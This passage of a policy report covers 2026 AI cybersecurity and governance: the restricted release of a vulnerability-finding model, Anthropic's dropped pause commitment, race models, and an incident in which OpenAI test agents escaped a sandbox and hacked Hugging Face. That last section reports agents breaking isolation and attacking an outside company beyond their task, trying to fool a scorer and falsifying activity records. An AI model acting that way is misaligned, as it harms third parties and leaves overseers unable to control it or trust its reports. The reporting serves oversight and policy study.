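Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Some were already close. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress on its own system. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on one cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. The comparison is rough because the two companies' models faced different tasks.

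Mythos may never have had much of a lead over other models. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it was better than they were at finding vulnerabilities. The best evidence against him comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. That result shows progress between Anthropic's own models but doesn't compare them with rivals' models. Anthropic acknowledges that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The lead was probably longer for carrying out complex attacks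 than for finding flaws.

A rival's model ends defenders' lead only if attackers can use it, and OpenAI also vets the users of its most capable security models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Attackers could use an open-weight model without being vetted. If open-weight models are six to twelve months behind closed ones, as O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025, one comparable to Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. The lead could end sooner if someone steals a model or customers resell their access.

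### How long repairs take

Repairs went slowly at first. Besides giving the model to its partners, Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Specialists, mostly from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 91% were real and confirmed 62% as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%.

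Anthropic gave some reasons to expect better. Most of the 90 days remained, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But it also called the low number a sign of a real problem, because its reports were going to maintainers who already had too much to do. Some had asked it to report more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws and so leaves out the slowest cases.

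Poor reports would waste some of maintainers' scarce time. The security company VulnCheck describes a set of findings that included three false alarms, an ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. It also points out that a maintainer must check whether an attacker could reach the faulty component and whether someone has already reported the flaw. The high share of real flaws among Anthropic's reports suggests that most of them deserved attention, but maintainers would still need to make these checks.

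Companies that repair their own code have an easier job. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a publicly available Claude model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By autumn, some large open-source projects were also patching quickly. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the software on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The figures from May are therefore a poor guide to how fast maintainers write patches now, and there is much less evidence on how fast users install them.

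Anthropic's subsidies went mainly to finding vulnerabilities, which had already become cheap. The $100 million in credits paid for use of the model, while the $4 million in donations could also pay people. There were too few people who could check a report, write a patch and make sure that it broke nothing else. Credits do help when the model drafts the patch, as it did for many of the partners. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, with patching as one of three priorities, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). But a volunteer still has to review the draft, and credits don't pay for that work.

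### A flaw in something nobody used

HAWK is an example of how easy a repair can be. It was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its security relied on the difficulty of recognising that two lattices (regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions) are the same shape seen in different ways.

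Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice would make an attack much easier, and Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and that the supervising researcher was not an expert in lattices. For the smallest version of HAWK, which existed only as a target for researchers, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack runs in under four hours on one large server. The larger versions, intended for real use, were weaker than their designers had thought but still impractical to attack.

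Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling its key size would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete with other schemes. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), earlier attacks had come very close, and a person reached similar results later the same week. Keeping the model from the public would therefore not have kept this weakness secret for long.

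Only one team had to decide on the repair, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The attack was also easy to check, since anyone could run it against the smallest version of HAWK and see whether it recovered a working key. Mythos Preview's other main result that month was a faster attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. This attack was too large to run in full. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

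The cryptographic library wolfSSL was a harder case. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers wrote a patch, but billions of devices use the library, and the patch protects only those that receive it. Publishing a patch can increase the danger to the rest, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code.

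Old equipment is the hardest to repair in time. A control system in a waterworks may be decades old, its supplier may have closed, and the operator may be unable to switch it off for an update. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find. According to The Record, the agency had told organisations earlier in the year to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposed old flaws. An organisation that has put off maintenance for twenty years cannot catch up in six months, however good its scanner is. It can still isolate its oldest machines from the internet, which helps even against flaws nobody has found yet.

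### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed to test defences by having AI models carry out the stages of an attack. They combined these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

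Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported that day.

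None of this measures how much of the increase AI caused. The Japanese figure counts breaches of every kind and does not separate out those involving AI, though many are thought to. The FBI's warning concerns what attackers were aiming at, not the damage they did. The NCSC comes closest to describing AI's part. It found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

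Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI against known weaknesses. In that case, attackers did not need a model as good as Mythos, so the autumn attacks are not evidence that restricting it had failed. They do show the limits of restricting the best model, which does little against someone who can get in because the victim never installed a two-year-old patch. People using AI carried out these attacks, whereas in the July breach of the software platform Hugging Face, AI agents acted without human instruction.

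### Who chooses the defenders

Restricted release lets a private company decide who gets protection first. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven launch partners. A small hospital had no realistic chance of joining them, though it may be less able to defend itself than Microsoft.

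Anthropic can reply that a repair to Linux or Firefox protects millions of people outside Project Glasswing, so it makes sense to start with the organisations that maintain such software. Any staged release of a dangerous model has to put somebody first, and releasing it to everyone at once would also have favoured attackers and those defenders who could move quickly. Access has since become much wider. This is a good defence of giving the Linux Foundation early access, but it is weaker for a bank that repairs its own internal systems, since its competitors' customers gain little.

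Outsiders also have trouble checking whether Anthropic chose well. Schneier complains that the company withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For many flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its report, which it can later use to prove that the report existed in April. But outsiders can't tell from a hash how serious the flaw is, or whether another organisation should have received the model first.

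In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over this work. The body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from organisations it turned down. In October Anthropic was still deciding on applications itself, with the US government involved in decisions on the highest level. The government's power over access goes beyond that role. After the June release it used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and when the restrictions on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic announced the model's return only for a set of US organisations. A foreign electricity company that relied on the model could therefore lose access without the company or its government having a say. An independent body would not change that as long as the model remained under US export law.

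## A company's promise to pause, and the competition that undid it

Anthropic decided for itself to restrict Mythos. Large developers also write their own rules for more dangerous models they have not built yet, in documents called safety frameworks. A framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer will have ready before it trains or releases such a model. A framework is a governance measure at the very start of a risk pathway, but the company imposes it on itself and can withdraw it.

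### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the safety levels of biological laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 2 covered the models of the day. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

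Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would have to make its computers secure enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model. It could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. The company would repeat its capability tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in computing power below the dangerous level, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering a warning would be tested again before it reached that level.

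Anthropic promised to stop training if a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition did not justify an exception, since Anthropic wrote that dangerous models at other companies would not make its own acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

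The commitment to pause survived three revisions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. But by the third, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

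These clauses make some sense, because withholding help protects few people if attackers can already get it from a rival's model. But when several developers have such a clause, one careless company can release all the others from their safeguards. Each developer also judges for itself whether a rival has been careless enough, and it profits from deciding that one has.

### What replaced it

Anthropic removed the general commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, for instance, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. The company itself promises ambitious security research, complete records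 of its important development work and systematic tests of its models' conduct, but does not guarantee a particular level of safety.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
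| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| It is in a close race with careless rivals | No commitment to delay |

In the first two situations, a delay sets Anthropic back relatively little, because it has a lead or its rivals are being careful too. The original promise was most demanding in the last situation, where the company now has discretion. A revision in April added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases not listed, and the company kept that sentence in the July version.

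Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states and judged it "currently not possible".

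Not all of these reasons support dropping the pause. Ambiguous tests are a reason to develop better ones, or to be cautious until they exist, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The third reason is close to the situation in which the company had promised to stop, since the 2023 commitment applied whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to make them safe. The case for the change therefore rests mostly on competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

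The old policy had some success where safeguards were affordable. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against biological misuse, which it introduced in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. The new policy adds regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, with outside review in some cases. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. These reports could give regulators and the public better reasons to act, but an unfavorable report does not oblige Anthropic to stop.

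### The critics

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some decided that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic could answer that the policy had always allowed changes with its board's approval, but in 2023 the company had said it expected most changes to be incremental. It also removed the commitment before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been hardest, so nobody learned whether the company would have stopped.

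Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the errors and misuse of existing chatbots. In her view, the company had only dropped a "veneer of safety". Her criticism would apply even if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause.

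On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a much larger group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The share offering raised more than $81 billion, the most on record, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. Within a week of publication, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

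It is unfair to say that Anthropic acted "quietly" in February, when it published the new text with a long explanation. The rest of the charge is harder to dismiss, because investors and employees may well have relied on a promise the company later withdrew. The signatories would struggle to agree on a remedy, though. They include Nate Soares, whose institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. Both can object to Anthropic's use of its reputation for safety even if they disagree about whether it should have paused.

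### Two developers and one prize

A small game with invented numbers shows how competition can defeat a promise like Anthropic's. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can work carefully, with a 1% risk of disaster if it wins, or fast, with a 10% risk. A disaster destroys the winner's prize, and the loser gets nothing in any case. Developers working at the same pace each win half the time, and a fast one beats a careful one 80% of the time. The average payoff is the chance of winning, times the chance of avoiding disaster, times 100:

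- If both are careful, each gets 0.5 × 0.99 × 100 = 49.5.
- If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one gets 0.8 × 0.90 × 100 = 72 and the careful one gets 0.2 × 0.99 × 100 = 19.8.
- If both are fast, each gets 0.5 × 0.90 × 100 = 45.

If its rival is careful, a developer scores 72 by working fast and 49.5 by working carefully. If the rival works fast, those scores fall to 45 and 19.8. Both developers therefore work fast. This is a coordination failure, because each would score higher if both were careful, and the risk of disaster would be 1% instead of 10%.

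Suppose one developer keeps a promise to be careful anyway. Its payoff falls from 45 to 19.8. Because the fast rival usually wins, the risk of disaster falls only from 10% to 8.2% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%), a fifth of the reduction the two could have achieved together.

Now suppose a court or regulator makes the winner pay 600 if it causes a disaster. Winning is then worth 90 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 on average with fast work and 99 − 0.01 × 600 = 93 with careful work. Multiplying these values by the chances of winning gives the middle column of payoffs below. Careful work is now best whatever the rival does, so the risk of disaster falls to 1%.

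| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | No penalty | Penalty of 600 | Penalty of 600 and new technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 49.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 72 | 24 | 52 |
| Careful | Fast | 19.8 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Fast | Fast | 45 | 15 | 32.5 |

Then engineers invent a technique that halves the risk of fast work, from 10% to 5%, and leaves the risk of careful work unchanged. Winning by fast work is now worth 95 − 0.05 × 600 = 65. Fast work is therefore worth more than careful work whether the rival is careful (52 against 46.5) or fast (32.5 against 18.6), so both developers go fast and the risk of disaster rises from 1% to 5%. The safety improvement makes disaster more likely because the penalty was only just large enough to deter fast work at the old level of risk. The penalty needed to make careful work the better choice against every rival rises from 525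 to about 1,204.

The result depends heavily on how much speed helps a developer win. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 60% of the time, the penalty of 600 would still keep both careful after the invention. The result also depends on the penalty staying fixed when the technology changes, and on developers having only two speeds to choose from, which means a small change in payoffs can produce a large jump in behaviour. If the technique also halved the risk of careful work, from 1% to 0.5%, fast work would still be the better choice. The winner must also expect to pay the penalty, which is doubtful when it is six times the prize and a bankrupt company could not pay it.

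The game leaves out the harm a catastrophe does to the loser. If the risks stay at their original levels but a disaster lowers each developer's payoff by 600, whichever of them causes it, careful work becomes the better response to a careful rival (43.5 versus 22.8). But fast work is still the better response to a fast rival (−15 versus −29.4), because a careful developer would usually lose the race and then suffer the rival's disaster anyway. Both being careful and both being fast are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. Anthropic's remaining commitment to match rivals that have strong safeguards makes sense in this version of the game, provided the company can check what those rivals are doing.

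### How large a lead buys safety

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A number *e*, for enmity, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and when *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

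Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also what a victory would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The second team holds back as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader's safety can therefore be at most Δ / *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises its safety to 0.4. Anthropic's policy since February follows much the same logic, because the company's promise to delay applies only while it has a significant lead.

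Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams also increased the danger. The danger generally grew as teams knew more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to neglect safety. This is a problem for proposals to make developers publish more about their models, but not for publishing safety methods, which doesn't reveal how close the race is.

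Governments might try to ease the competitive pressure by paying for some of the computing power that developers need. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager modelled this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), with developers dividing their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. In their model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer could make the chance of disaster as small as one liked. A smaller subsidy usually reduced the risk if it went to a developer much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but often increased the risk if that developer was only somewhat more concerned. When developers were evenly matched, raising the price of computing power improved safety only if extra spending increased performance faster than it increased safety.

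A developer can use a general subsidy for computing power to move faster, which makes it very different from a subsidy for a particular safeguard. A government that wanted to use a general subsidy would have to choose one company to favor, make the subsidy very large, and be right that this company was much more careful than the rest.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race quantitatively. It covers the period from when AI can do the engineering work of building new AI to when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. Any of them could cause a loss of control or another catastrophic failure, which would threaten all three. Slower progress gives safety research more time but also means more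 months of living with dangerous systems.

In the main scenario, racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe. The rule would nearly halt capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. A milder rule that delayed the finish by at most a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

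To explain the gap, Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. The model adds up each month's danger into a cumulative hazard, where a value of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Laboratories bound by a common rule would accept another month if it reduced this hazard by at least 0.0025, which matches the monthly discount they apply to later profits. A racing laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the figure triples to 0.0075. The laboratory also fears losing the prize to one of its two rivals, which adds another 0.075. It would therefore require a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

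If only one laboratory slows to the common pace, the others reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, close to the one fifth in the two-developer game. Both results support Anthropic's view that pausing alone would do much less than pausing together, but because the risk still falls in both cases, they don't support its stronger suggestion that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. For that, Anthropic would have to show that leaving the front of the race would do other damage, for instance to safety research or to its influence on governments. That may be true, but these models don't include such effects.

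Gan also finds that better safety research leads laboratories to speed up. If safety research became 25% more productive and laboratories kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing laboratories raise their research share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. The two-developer game shows the same effect but exaggerates it, because its developers cannot change speed gradually. If laboratories can adjust gradually, as in Gan's model, better safety techniques still reduce the risk, but by less than they would if laboratories didn't speed up.

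Gan examines a real agreement, the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Earlier that month, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the risk of human extinction and heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #81*. The accord is voluntary and provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does nothing to slow the race. If the audits led every laboratory to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%. The same effort under a common rule would lower it to about 4%.

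In the model, laboratories would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, so all would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publications come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read them too. The model also does not cover misuse. Restricted release of an AI system like Mythos depends on lead time, which immediate publication could remove, so publishing might reduce the danger from racing but increase the danger from misuse.

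Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into research, and fitted the strength of competition to produce that share. The contrast between 18 and 69 months therefore follows from these assumptions and does not measure how much competition speeds up real companies. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. Competition for the prize also explains less of the gap in this case. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the laboratories choose the assumed research share.

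### When people fall behind

Models of this kind assume that developers calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports how people played a race in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

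The results did not support the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those with 60%, and a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict players' choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to respond to a rival's unsafe choice by choosing unsafe development themselves. In the fullest statistical analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after a rival had made one.

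The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. But when the researchers controlled for other influences, the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on what the player had done in the previous round. Since the researchers did not predict either pattern, another experiment should test both before anyone bases a policy on them.

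Even if the experiment were repeated successfully, its players' situation would still differ greatly from an AI company's. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer's disaster could kill people who had no part in the race. A company also has a board, employees who may resign and customers who may leave, and its managers can talk to their rivals. Calibrated models can include the shared danger, but they need values for the probability of catastrophe and the benefit of winning, and there has been no past race to build superintelligence from which to estimate either. Neither kind of study can establish whether OpenAI or Google would have slowed down if Anthropic had paused.

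According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a real pause would need several large companies to stop at the same time, in several countries including the United States and China, under rules that everyone could verify. Five months later, without waiting for those conditions, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A company may therefore hold back even without a binding promise or an agreement from rivals to do the same.

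This pause is narrower than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered training as well as release. A company that stops releasing models can keep building better ones, and in Gan's model research drives the race. Anthropic could use any computing power it saves by serving fewer customers for safety research, lowering the risk, or for capability research, raising it.

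## The Hugging Face breach: who had to report, investigate and pay

A developer that stops releasing models still runs its newest ones internally, where they can also do harm. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools with little human direction) broke out of a security test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. A sudden loss of control might begin this way, with agents getting past a leading developer's barriers and attacking an uninvolved company. The damage in this case was far from catastrophic. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and affected nothing else that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It was unclear whether OpenAI had to tell anyone about the breach.

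### What happened in the test

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran both without the safeguards in its customers' versions and relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the agents away from the internet and from one another.

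The fullest outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some recognised that it was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

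Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. They could already produce the answers, but expected that the program might check how they had got them. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. Some agents also faked parts of their activity records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

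The sandbox separated the agents from one another and from the internet. Both separations depended on the same internal service, which supplied the agents with software, and both failed when the agents learned to misuse it. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August calls for overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

### Who knew what, and who told whom

OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's public notice give the following sequence:

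| Date in 2026 | What people knew | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | No outside notice on record |
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's responders found agents in a security test probing its internal network. On-call staff advised that the test could go on | No outside notice on record |
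| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July | OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the service's software, about the flaw on 6 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion that week | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose | Hugging Face told the public, and said it had told law enforcement |
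| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the breach but not of its own part in it | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to files containing Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies' evidence matched |
| 21 July | OpenAI knew that its models had carried out the attack | OpenAI told the public |

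OpenAI staff had therefore seen agents communicating and reaching the internet more than six weeks before the attack. But in early July, the leaders of incident response still did not understand how important the message board was. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The events in May may have contributed to the attack, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet existed.

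The two companies were also in contact for three days before either realised that they were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but on 16 July its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) still described the attacker's model as unknown.

Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered that investigation. When Hugging Face's staff asked the models to analyse the attack records, the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Such vetting is more useful if likely victims complete it before an attack.

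### California's threshold

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and the state's attorney general enforces the penalties.

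Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition applies only after someone has been harmed. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from the theft of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

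The Hugging Face breach injured no one and cost far less than a billion dollars. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

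That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. It applies only to the one part of the definition that does not require harm, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking and did not plan for the agents to create false records. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, but the case was closer than the lack of injuries suggests.

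A report to the state might not have informed anyone else. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. State legislators and the governor can see them, but possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The office's first report on the incidents it hears of is not due until 2027. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition, so they would have made no difference here either.

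### Europe's duty and the research exemption

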